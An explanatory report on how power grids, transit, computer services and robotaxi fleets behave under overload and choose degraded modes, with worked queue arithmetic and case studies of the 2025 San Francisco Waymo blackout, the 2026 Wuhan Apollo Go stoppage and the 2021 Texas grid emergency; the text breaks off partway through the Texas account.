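# Safe degraded modes for AI-run infrastructure under overload

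## What overload is and what a degraded mode does

PJM operates the power grid for 13 US states and Washington, D.C. On 13 and 14 October 2026, the weather was unseasonably warm and PJM had only 66% of its generating fleet's capacity available. It issued a series of emergency procedures and called on customers who are paid in advance to cut their use when power is short, and the grid kept running.

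An overload is a period in which demand arrives faster than a system can serve it. PJM acted on two tight days to prevent an overload. Metro lines, airports, parcel networks and computer services also become overloaded, and algorithms now make many of the decisions in all of these systems. Designers therefore have to choose a degraded mode in advance, which is a reduced way of operating that the system enters when it cannot give full service.

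How soon a system needs its degraded mode depends on whether capacity means nominal or effective capacity. Nominal capacity is the rate of service a system can deliver when it runs as designed. Effective capacity is the rate it delivers in practice, after losses to crowding, congestion, faults or poor control. Souder (2026), in *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality*, puts the generation out of service that October week at more than 61,000 megawatts (MW), which implies a fleet of about 180,000 MW with some 118,000 MW available. Over two-thirds of the unavailable generation was down for planned maintenance or construction, which owners schedule for the mild months, and about 15,000 MW was out unexpectedly. Transmission limits can also keep working plants from delivering power where it is needed. PJM (2026) told its operating committee that, during two hot spells around September,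 these limits "bottled" generation that would have served congested zones in Washington, Maryland and Virginia.

A degraded mode can give everyone a little less service or give some people none. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* reports that under high load Google Search favours results from higher-ranked pages, with some loss of accuracy, and recomputes the results once the load falls. Load shedding means deliberately refusing or disconnecting some demand so that the rest can be served. Admission control limits how much demand enters a system, so that queues form outside it. The commuter railway NJ Transit used a blunt form of admission control during the 2026 football World Cup. *NJ Transit lost nearly $4M on World Cup service* (Warren, 2026) reports that for four hours before each match at the Meadowlands, the railway reserved its part of New York's Penn Station for people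 with match tickets and sent everyone else to another line and a change of trains at Newark. The rule was fixed and could be applied with a ticket check.

A fallback is the controller, rule or person that takes over when the normal controller cannot cope. A fallback may maintain full service, as when a dispatcher takes over from a failed computer and keeps every train running. A working computer may also enter a degraded mode by reducing its own service, without handing over control. Someone has to choose what triggers the degraded mode. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large computer services, lists processor use, response time and queue length among the possible triggers, and warns that an overly complex scheme can put a server into degraded mode when this is not wanted.

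### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose demand arrives at a rate *a* and the system can serve it at a rate *c*. While *a* exceeds *c*, the backlog grows at a rate of *a* − *c*. It shrinks only when *a* falls below *c*, and stays the same when the two are equal.

In an invented example, demand runs at 110 units an hour, which could be passengers or parcels, for two hours and then drops to 80. Capacity is 100 throughout in one version, and in the other, crowding cuts it to 95 while there is a queue.

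| End of hour | Demand in that hour | Backlog at capacity 100 | Backlog at capacity 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 110 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 15 |
| 4 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

At a capacity of 100, the backlog peaks at 20 units and then clears in one hour. Each queued unit adds one unit-hour of delay for every hour it waits, so the total delay is the area under the backlog curve. Here that area is a triangle three hours wide and 20 units high, or 30 unit-hours. If capacity falls 5%, to 95, the backlog peaks at 30 units and takes two hours to clear. The triangle is then four hours wide and 30 units high, so the total delay doubles to 60 unit-hours.

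The loss widens the gap between demand and capacity during the peak from 10 units an hour to 15. After the peak, it reduces the spare capacity available to clear the queue from 20 units an hour to 15. Someone who arrives at the very end of the peak waits 12 minutes in the uncrowded version and 19 in the crowded one.

With the same figures, admission control halves the total delay. If the crowding happens on the platform and staff hold the queue outside the station instead, the platform keeps serving 100 units an hour and the delay falls back to 30 unit-hours. Load shedding would turn away 10 units an hour for two hours. No queue would form, but 20 units would go without service or come back later. No policy can raise service above capacity, as a short proof shows, but good control can keep effective capacity from falling below nominal.

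Engineers have described drops like the one from 100 to 95 in computer services, where they can be much steeper. Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, which draws on experience at Amazon, distinguishes throughput, the number of requests per second that clients send to a server, from goodput, the share that the server handles without error and soon enough for the client to use the answer. An overloaded server slows down, so clients reach their time limit and stop waiting. The work already done on their requests is wasted, and many clients send the requests again. When services call one another in several layers and each layer retries its failed calls, the load multiplies on the way down, until the retries sustain the overload after its original cause has passed.

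Google's chapter illustrates the effect of retries with a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It refuses 100, which return a second later on top of the usual traffic. The server then receives 10,200 requests and refuses 200, and the load keeps growing. In the formula, crowding lowers *c*, while retries raise *a*. Passengers on a platform only lower *c*, since a person who fails to board the train is still one person. Both companies describe software that follows hand-written rules, rather than a learned controller, whose decisions come from training on data or simulation.

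### Overload and component failure

Component failure differs from overload in that a part stops working, whatever the demand. A metro train can break down on an empty line, while crowds leaving a concert can overload a line that has no faults. In practice, each tends to cause the other, and operators often face both at once.

When part of a system fails, its work shifts to the remaining parts, which can overload them and cause further failures. In an example from Google's chapter, one cluster of servers is handling 1,000 requests a second when a neighbouring cluster fails, raising the first cluster's load to 1,200. Its servers run short of memory or processing time and begin to crash, and the number of requests it completes falls well below the original 1,000. Automatic load balancers, which follow fixed rules for spreading traffic, then send the stranded requests to clusters further away,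 and the failures can spread across a whole service within a couple of minutes. Moving work to the surviving parts is the right response to a fault only when they have capacity to spare, because parts that are nearly full can fail under the extra load.

Recovering from a collapse caused by overload takes a much larger cut in load than preventing one. Google's chapter describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Cutting the load by a tenth before the collapse would have prevented it. Afterwards, even a cut to 9,000 will almost certainly not be enough, because most of the servers are down and each one that restarts is immediately overloaded. If a tenth of them are healthy, the load has to fall by about nine-tenths, to about 1,000, before the service can recover. The figures are illustrative, but this difference is why operators shed load early.

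Overload and failure are also entangled on power grids. On 20 July 2026 the Southwest Power Pool, which operates the grid for 14 central US states, met record demand in a heat wave just as several power plants tripped offline. McLaughlin (2026), in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts*, reports that the operator declared its level-three alert, which means it was using some or all of its operating reserves to serve demand, and lowered the threat level a couple of hours later without having cut anyone off. This is good evidence that failures deepen an overload, but only weak evidence that overload broke the plants, because plants trip for many reasons. Overload can cause failures elsewhere on a grid. A line that carries too much current heats up, protective equipment disconnects it, and its current moves to neighbouring lines that may already be close to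 their own limits. Grid operators occasionally order controlled blackouts to stop outages from cascading in this way. They usually use rotating outages, which cut power to one district after another so that each is off for a limited time.

### What can wait and what cannot

The queue arithmetic assumes that demand can wait. Passengers and parcels can, although the delay wastes time and causes missed deadlines, and a queue moves work from a busy hour to the quieter hour after it. Aircraft can wait easily on the ground but burn fuel while they wait in the air, so traffic managers prefer to delay a flight before it takes off. Requests to a computer can wait only seconds. If a server needs 100 milliseconds for each request and lets a queue build up to ten times the number it can work on at once, a new request takes 1.1 seconds, with 1 second of it spent waiting. According to Google's chapter,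 a user whose search has sat in a queue for ten seconds has probably refreshed the page, so an answer to the first request is useless.

Electricity generation and consumption have to match from second to second, so a grid cannot queue customers' demand until more supply is available. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the supply drops below its standard value, 60 hertz in North America. If it drops far enough, plants disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage. Batteries and reservoirs help by acting as extra generators until their stored energy runs out.

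In a version of the invented case with power instead of passengers, demand is again 110 against a capacity of 100 for two hours. The grid fails to deliver 20 unit-hours of energy, but no backlog forms, so there is nothing to clear in the third hour. When the shortage occurs, the operator has to choose which customers go without power, because a grid has no default like the order of arrival that a station can use.

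The use of electricity can sometimes wait. A water heater can run at night, and a factory can stop a line for the afternoon. Operators buy this flexibility, which they call demand response, and PJM's October measures drew on it. *Largest US power grid PJM orders emergency curbs* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that on 3 July 2026 PJM had ordered such cuts from industrial and household customers under contract. Meters don't record the electricity that customers would have used without the cuts, so this demand can only be estimated, unlike a queue at a station, which can be counted. An early estimate put the previous day's peak at about 163,000 MW, and McLaughlin notes that demand response had held the figure down.

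How quickly load must be shed also determines whether relays or operators do it. Relays are devices that automatically disconnect whole districts within moments when the frequency falls below a set point. Operators shed load manually when they have minutes to act. *Reliability Standards-EOP-011-1*, a since-superseded standard for North American grids, lists what an operator's emergency plan has to cover, including public appeals, cuts in the utilities' own consumption, demand response and manual shedding. It also calls for as little overlap as possible between manual and automatic cuts, because relays can't protect the grid by disconnecting districts that operators have already switched off. Both the relay settings and the plan are fixed rules, written long before the emergency.

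### What algorithms decide in 2026

"AI-run" covers systems of very different kinds, and it matters which one is in charge when demand outruns supply.

Fixed rules, in which a person has specified both the condition and the response, handle most of the fast and dangerous tasks. Grid relays follow such rules, as do driverless metros. Trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro have run without drivers since 1998, under automatic control that keeps them a safe distance apart. In an overload, such a system responds as its designers specified, so its behaviour is easy to inspect but limited by what they foresaw.

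Optimisers search for the best plan under a model of costs and limits that people specify. Parcel companies use them to order a driver's stops, and grid operators use them for dispatch, the choice of which power plants run and how hard. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reported that AI had saved money at two US utilities, with $20 million credited to dispatch optimisation and up to $100,000 an hour to forecasting. These savings don't show how the same software would perform if a third of the power plants were unavailable.

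Learned controllers with direct authority over a public service seem to be much rarer. A clear case is ride-hailing, where the US company Lyft rolled out matching software in 2021 that learns from live data to estimate a driver's future earnings, and uses the estimate in pairing drivers with riders. Even here, the learned part only supplies the estimate, and an optimiser does the pairing. A poor match wastes only a few minutes, which may be why learning has gone further in ride-hailing than in power supply.

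Advisory tools give a forecast or a recommendation to a person who then decides, and most of the new AI on power grids is of this kind. PJM uses HyperQ, a tool it deployed with Google's Tapestry project, to review applications from new generators to connect to the grid. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan (2026) describes it as a way to free staff time and says, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." Khan is PJM's chief strategy officer, so this is a statement of company policy, though it doesn't bind other operators. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI that comes closer to the control room by managing grid operations and supporting operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

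*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven outputs and outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to retrace which data an AI system had used, what action it took and why. That would be hard to defend if an AI controller had just cut power to a city, and it is awkward even for a forecast.

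A tool that only gives advice can still affect an overload. If it forecasts too little demand, owners take too many plants out for maintenance, and the operator has less capacity available when the warm week arrives. A human operator still makes the final decision, but can choose only among the options that earlier forecasts have left open.

### Three disputes

People who design and run these systems disagree about which fallback is safest. An automated vehicle that cannot continue must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. Stopping is a sensible choice for a single car on a quiet street. It is less clearly safe for a fleet, as when Waymo's robotaxis stalled across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and it is not an option for a power grid, which has to keep running. The alternatives are to hand control to a person or to continue with reduced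 service, and both can also fail.

They also disagree about whether better control can substitute for missing capacity. The idea is appealing because, in the invented queue, control that prevents crowding halves the delay without adding trains. PJM's experience is evidence against it. Souder counts 15 days in 2025 and 2026 on which PJM called on demand response, against eight in the ten years before. He calls the emergency measures important but says that they "alone may not be enough", and describes new generation as critical. A grid operator has an interest in seeing more power plants built, but that interest does not easily explain the increase in demand-response days.

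The last dispute is over who should lose service. In July 2026 PJM had approval to curtail data centres and other large users "as a last resort" (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid*). By October the Department of Energy had issued nine orders that year letting PJM direct such users to switch to their own backup generators to spare other customers, but PJM had not yet used that authority. At Penn Station, match-ticket holders, who had paid $98 for the round trip, got the trains, and regular commuters changed at Newark.

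## The case for stopping or asking a person

Engineers have long preferred dangerous machines to stop when something fails. Railways already worked this way in the nineteenth century. In George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, a drop in pressure along the train applies the brakes, so a burst hose stops the train instead of leaving it without brakes. Signal engineers wired their circuits so that a broken wire or a dead battery turns the signal red. Engineers call these designs fail-safe. They rely on mechanics and fixed rules, not on anything learned from data.

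Stopping a vehicle removes the kinetic energy that lets it do damage in a collision. That energy is half the vehicle's mass times the square of its speed, so a two-tonne car carries about 190 kilojoules at 50 km/h, a quarter of that at 25 km/h and none at rest. Other vehicles can still hit the stopped car.

Stopping is also easy to verify. A test team can trigger a fault at each speed and load a vehicle will meet and measure the stopping distance. The team can't test every case of driving on with a faulty sensor, because the result depends on the road, the weather and what other road users do.

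Asking a person lets the system handle situations its designers did not anticipate. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, a driverless car may encounter a fallen power line or a police officer directing traffic. Someone looking through the car's cameras can often recognise these at once, unless long hours of monitoring a reliable system have weakened that skill. The software only has to detect that its own confidence is low, which is not trivial but is easier than handling every unusual situation.

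A train can stop fairly safely almost anywhere on the line, even if passengers are stuck between stations, because signals keep the next train out of that stretch of track. Roads have no similar system to keep other drivers away from a car that has stopped in a traffic lane.

### The minimal risk condition

Automated driving adopted the idea under the name "minimal risk condition". SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses the term in J3016, its classification of driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. The vehicle stops to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At level 3 the system may call on a person in the car, who has to be ready to take over. At level 4 it has to reach the minimal risk condition without that person's help.

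Under J3016, a car's fallback may be to halt in its lane, pull over or drive back to a depot, depending on what has gone wrong. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a legal scholar, describes four years of pushing for a minimum standard for these stops. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. On that reading, the car has not reached its fallback and is still waiting for someone else to provide one.

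Rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026 require manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to describe how their systems achieve a minimal risk condition. According to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), manufacturers must also describe a "failure mitigation strategy", a controlled stop for when the system can't achieve that condition.

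### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on a Saturday before Christmas, Fortune reported, and traffic lights across much of the city went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars there. Their driving software depends heavily on trained models, but the company wrote the rule for dark signals by hand, and it has the car treat the junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases the car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. The worker sends advice about the safest action but doesn't steer, and the car then usually drives on by itself, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

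This worked for several hours. In answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and reported no notable trouble at them in the early afternoon. But *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes at least one problem. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., a Waymo car was blocking traffic, and they had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to recall some cars because its own facilities had lost power.

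At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above its usual level. Waymo gave no reason for the timing, though the sun set at about that hour. Remote staff took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply. One resident counted five of them crowding the junction outside their home. At 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the ride service and increased its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots. The service resumed the next day, except in areas that were still without power.

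An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. A Muni transit vehicle was delayed 41 minutes. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew heading to an active fire, and the dispatcher who called Waymo to have it moved was still on hold ten minutes later. Waymo's hotline for emergency services, a second queue for human help, was overloaded too. By SFMTA's count, dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

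Waymo counted 829 cars that had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 64 required someone to fetch the car. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. It reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the following week, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there were more than four crossings for each stop.

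The city counted 42 reported incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. Most came from calls to 311, the city's non-emergency line, and the others from 911 calls and staff reports. These records were not designed for evaluating robotaxis, and the city admits that the effects of the blackout and of the cars are hard to separate. It probably missed many incidents because its staff had more urgent work than recording them. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city found at least four such incidents. The busiest period for reports was 6 to 8 p.m., after the suspension of new trips, which did nothing to move cars already stuck at junctions.

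Waymo says the blackout caused a concentrated spike in requests to its remote staff, which created a backlog and delayed their answers. Outside experts had at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network, and with it the cars' link to those staff. Within days, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, had reached a view similar to Waymo's. Fortune quotes him calling it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

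### Remote help as a limited resource

Such a backlog could form in a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars. During a blackout, each moving car asks for help three times an hour, and remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. If all the cars were moving, they would send 2,400 requests an hour, so a queue builds up. Cars in the queue stand still and send no new requests. The queue stops growing when only 200 cars are still moving, because they send 600 requests an hour, which the staff can answer. The other 600 cars are waiting, and at 600 answers an hour each waits about an hour.

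If each moving car sends *r* requests an hour and the staff answer *s*, the number of cars that can keep moving is *s*/*r*, however many the company owns. On an ordinary day, with one request per car every two hours, the 800 cars would send 400 an hour and the staff would cope easily. The staff can keep up with at most one request per car every 80 minutes. If requests come more often than that, the queue grows quickly. Starting from no queue, about 240 cars are waiting after 10 minutes and 380 after 20.

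| Change to the invented fleet | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Half as many requests per moving car | 400 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| 600 cars parked off the street beforehand | 200 | 0 | None |

The last row assumes that requests arrive evenly, but real requests come in bursts, so a few cars would still wait. Even so, parking three-quarters of the fleet doesn't reduce the number of rides, because the staff can keep only 200 cars moving in either case. If the other 600 stayed in service, they would stand in the road. Parking them is admission control applied to the company's own vehicles, and this arithmetic underlies Koopman's complaint that Waymo suspended service too late.

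The example leaves out that stopped cars can create new obstacles, which make the cars still moving need help more often. At four requests per car per hour instead of three, only 150 cars keep going. Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of the answers therefore matters too, because advice to a boxed-in car doesn't help until the car in front has moved. A company that handles each request separately can suffer longer delays than the staff shortage alone would cause.

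Waymo has not published its staffing or its request rate, and the example probably exaggerates. Its 1,593 long stops come to about two per car over 11 hours. But the changes it announced afterwards fit the formula. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context at dark signals and lowers *r*. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in confirmation requests, so that people can start parking cars or taking other measures sooner. Waymo says in its blog post that it introduced the requests out of caution in its early days, that they worked in smaller outages, and that it is now refining them to match the size of its fleet.

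Waymo's list did not include adding staff. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. Cummings and Koopman both want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. The arithmetic supports their concern about size, since the same staff and the same cautious rule would have kept a fleet of 200 moving.

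### California's response

At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo would not say how many of its cars had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported the refusal, and Waymo released the figures three weeks later. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its current rulemaking. San Francisco instead wanted every company to write an emergency plan scaled to its fleet size, consult the city about it and test it in joint exercises. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal from one commissioner, covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It has no section on stoppages or emergency plans, but it leaves the proceeding open.

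The California DMV went further with its April rules, which require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. The DMV may also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The DMV had published its first draft in August 2024, and many of the provisions carry out a law from that year, so they were not a reaction to the blackout.

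A 30-second answer would be a large improvement on a 53-minute call. The two-minute rule is harder to meet in a blackout, because a car waiting for permission to cross a junction can't leave the zone until somebody answers its request. The DMV's summary lists licences, permits and training for remote staff, but no minimum number of staff per car.

Companies must also report each "vehicle immobilization" and say whether several of their cars were immobilised at once. The definition covers a stop in an active lane that ends only when someone retrieves or drives the car. Most of the stops in San Francisco would fall outside it, because over 96% of the cars eventually drove on. A company whose cars blocked a city for an hour could therefore have few immobilizations to report.

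A California bill, SB 1246, would set standards for remote operators and for technicians who go to the scene. It was awaiting an Assembly vote in August, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026). Conklin lobbies for California's cities, which support the bill. In November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", but *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) links that order to more recent incidents.

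### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months after the San Francisco blackout, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of the road in Wuhan one night, this time without a power cut. The traffic police issued a bulletin that gave a system fault as the preliminary finding. It said that the passengers had left the cars safely, that nobody was hurt and that the investigation was continuing. Baidu's customer service confirmed the next day that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout the city. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), which quotes the bulletin, noted in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or the details of its repairs.

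All the more specific details come from the press and from passengers. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 80 to 100 cars stopped, many of them on the city's ring roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu, which summarises news reports, gives at least 100. The 凤凰网 article also reports several rear-end crashes, which is compatible with the police statement that nobody was hurt. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped each car where it was. The lost connection is plausible, and one passenger recalled an agent blaming a network fault, but neither Baidu nor the police has confirmed it.

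Passengers' waits for help varied widely. One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger then pressed the SOS button, reached an agent in seconds and got out. Another pressed the button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then needed more than 20 calls to get through, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). A third spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

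If the press account is right, the Wuhan incident began as a component failure and became an overload. Unlike in San Francisco, where too many cars requested help at once, the cars in Wuhan could not receive answers, so extra remote staff would not have kept them moving. A fixed rule then stopped them all, perhaps as its designers intended, and the stopped cars overloaded the phone lines and the recovery crews.

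Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stayed shut for about four months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China also froze new robotaxi authorisations nationally and resumed them in July. In early August users could again book cars in three of Wuhan's less central districts, but the return is still incomplete. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that local officials said Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

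China issued its first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The government released a draft for consultation in February, before the Wuhan stoppage, so the stoppage cannot have prompted the standard, though it may have influenced the wording.

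The clause relevant to Wuhan covers the loss of remote help. According to 凤凰网, the version that the drafters completed on 16 June requires the driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself, using what is on board, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It may not leave the problem to remote staff. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance, but the wording of this clause may have changed between June and July. Under the June version, a car that loses its connection could still stop, for instance by pulling over, as long as it can do so unaided.

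Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require one remote safety officer per car by default, though with approval one officer may cover up to three. If a driverless car is immobilised, the company must send someone within 15 minutes. Both requirements are in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the rules. Employing one officer for every three cars is expensive and loses much of the saving from removing the driver. If a fleet lost its connection, the remote officers could not help, and only the crews on the road could.

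### When a whole fleet stops

Suppose that each of 800 cars is stopped 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average eight are stopped at once, and almost never more than 20. Traffic flows around them, and a small crew can deal with them. Now suppose that the cars stop just as often, but all at the same time and for the same reason. The streets are clear for 99% of the year and have 800 stopped cars in them for the other 1%. The average is still eight, and a safety test on a single car would not reveal the difference.

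The fail-safe argument fails for fleets. A stopped car hits nobody, but in San Francisco stopped cars endangered people waiting for ambulances. A blackout or a lost connection affects every car of the same make at once, and it happens when the emergency services are busiest. San Francisco's fire department had 58% more calls than on an average day. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis in the road. Waymo called the blackout a "novel challenge" for its fleet, but Cummings's reply that California loses power all the time is more persuasive.

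Defenders of waiting can reasonably reply that guessing at a dark junction may be worse. Because Waymo's cars share their software, the whole fleet could repeat a mistaken guess at junctions full of confused drivers and pedestrians. A collision could kill someone, which is worse than a traffic jam that eventually clears. Defenders can add that the cars crossed thousands of dark signals and that caution led to long stops in only a minority of cases.

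The strength of the reply depends on how often the guess would be wrong. If the cars had made all 7,000 crossings without asking, and one crossing in 10,000 had ended in a crash, the expected number of crashes would be 0.7, and it would be hard to justify holding up ambulances to prevent that. At one in 500, the expected number would be 14, and waiting would look right. The best evidence would be the share of requests in which remote staff told the car not to go, but neither of Waymo's accounts includes it. Waymo presumably knows the figure, and its decision to have the cars cross "more decisively" suggests that it is low, but the company also has a financial reason to prefer fewer stops, since it earns money only when its cars move.

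Waymo eventually ordered its cars to pull over and park, then return to depots in waves. This was an alternative to both guessing and freezing. Pulling over is still a stop, and it keeps most of the benefits of fail-safe design. But each car must reach the kerb without help, and someone must give the order while the junctions are still passable. Waymo gave it almost an hour after the requests began to pile up.

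## The case for running on with less service

A power grid cannot stop safely, because water pumps, phone masts and hospitals would all lose their supply at once. Restarting takes hours, because most power stations need outside electricity to run their own pumps and fans. Operators begin with the few stations that can start unaided, use them to start the others, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that demand does not exceed generation again.

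Many engineers hold that a grid short of power should disconnect some customers early to keep the rest supplied. In Britain in August 2019, automatic relays cut off about 5% of demand, and the system was back to normal within 45 minutes, according to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by the energy regulator, Ofgem. Customers lost at most as much energy as the whole country uses in about two and a quarter minutes. Spain lost its entire supply in April 2025, and *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) puts full restoration at 16 hours. If power had returned evenly over that time, the loss would equal eight hours of national demand, about 200 times the British figure relative to the size of the grid. Many parts of Spain got their power back much sooner, so the true ratio is smaller. The two events also had different causes, and the relays that worked in Britain could not have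 contained the Spanish blackout.

### Why the frequency falls

In a shortage, the power that the turbines fail to supply comes out of the kinetic energy stored in the generators' heavy rotors. As the rotors slow down, the frequency at first falls at this rate:

rate of fall = (shortfall × normal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored energy)

During the Texas emergency of February 2021, the spinning rotors on the state's grid stored at least 254 gigawatt-seconds of energy. A gigawatt-second is the energy a 1,000 MW power station delivers in one second. If that grid suddenly lost 1,000 MW of generation, its frequency would start to fall by 1 × 60 ÷ (2 × 254), or about 0.12 Hz per second. If nothing slowed the fall, the frequency would take about six seconds to drop from 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, the level at which relays would start disconnecting districts.

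In practice, motors and governors slow the fall in frequency. Motors turn more slowly at a lower frequency and use less power. Governors, which open a turbine's valves when its speed drops, raise the output of power stations within seconds, but only if the stations have spare capacity. A 500 MW unit already producing 475 MW can add only 25 MW.

A grid with little spare output is therefore fragile even when supply and demand balance. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, measured this effect. At 1:18 a.m., a unit producing 133 MW, about 0.2% of demand, tripped and lowered the frequency by 0.03 Hz. Two minutes later a much smaller unit tripped, and each lost megawatt lowered the frequency about two-thirds faster than in the first trip.

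### The emergency steps in order

Operators try the least harmful measures first. The thresholds below are the ones ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, used in 2021. Other grids use different numbers but a similar sequence. The operators' thresholds and the relay settings are fixed rules, and people apply the first three.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Reserves below 2,300 MW, with no recovery expected within 30 minutes | Level 1: operators call on customers who are paid to cut their use within 30 minutes |
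| Reserves below 1,750 MW, or frequency that operators cannot keep above 59.91 Hz | Level 2: operators call on customers who can cut within 10 minutes, and on large interruptible customers |
| Reserves below 1,430 MW | Level 3: operators order utilities to cut off ordinary customers, in rotation if possible |
| Frequency down to 59.7 Hz | Interruptible customers' equipment disconnects automatically |
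| Frequency down to 59.3 Hz | Relays disconnect the first 5% of demand |

The reserves are power stations running below their maximum output and customers who have agreed to be cut off suddenly. ERCOT set its minimum reserve at 2,300 MW to cover the simultaneous loss of a nuclear unit and the next largest unit. Up to 60% of that minimum could come from these customers, who are mostly industrial and are paid to accept the risk.

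Some voluntary reductions are unpaid. On the afternoon of 14 February 2021, the Southwest Power Pool, ERCOT's northern neighbour, asked its utilities to appeal to the public to save electricity starting the next day. Appeals cost little, but an operator can't know in advance how many people will respond. Contracts are more dependable, and ERCOT got about 850 MW from its contracted 30-minute customers when it reached level 1.

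Taking one step can use up the protection that another was meant to provide. At 1:11 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT's operators manually called on the interruptible customers, and demand fell by 423 MW within five minutes. But these customers were also part of the automatic reserve, and their contribution to it fell from 907 MW to 391 MW. The operators had improved the balance between supply and demand at that moment but weakened the response to the next failure.

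Rotating outages are the last step people carry out. After that, under-frequency relays disconnect customers automatically. Engineers divide the relays into stages so that a small shortage disconnects few people. The 50 Hz grids of continental Europe have six stages between 49.0 and 48.0 Hz, according to *Spain’s Historic Blackout Blamed On Poor Voltage Control* (2025).

### Texas, February 2021

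Texas went through almost the whole sequence in two hours. On the evening of 14 February, in severe cold, demand on ERCOT's grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. At about 10 p.m. power stations began to fail quickly, mostly because equipment froze, and within three hours the grid had lost another 6,000 MW. ERCOT declared level 1 at 12:15 a.m. and level 2 at 1:07 a.m.

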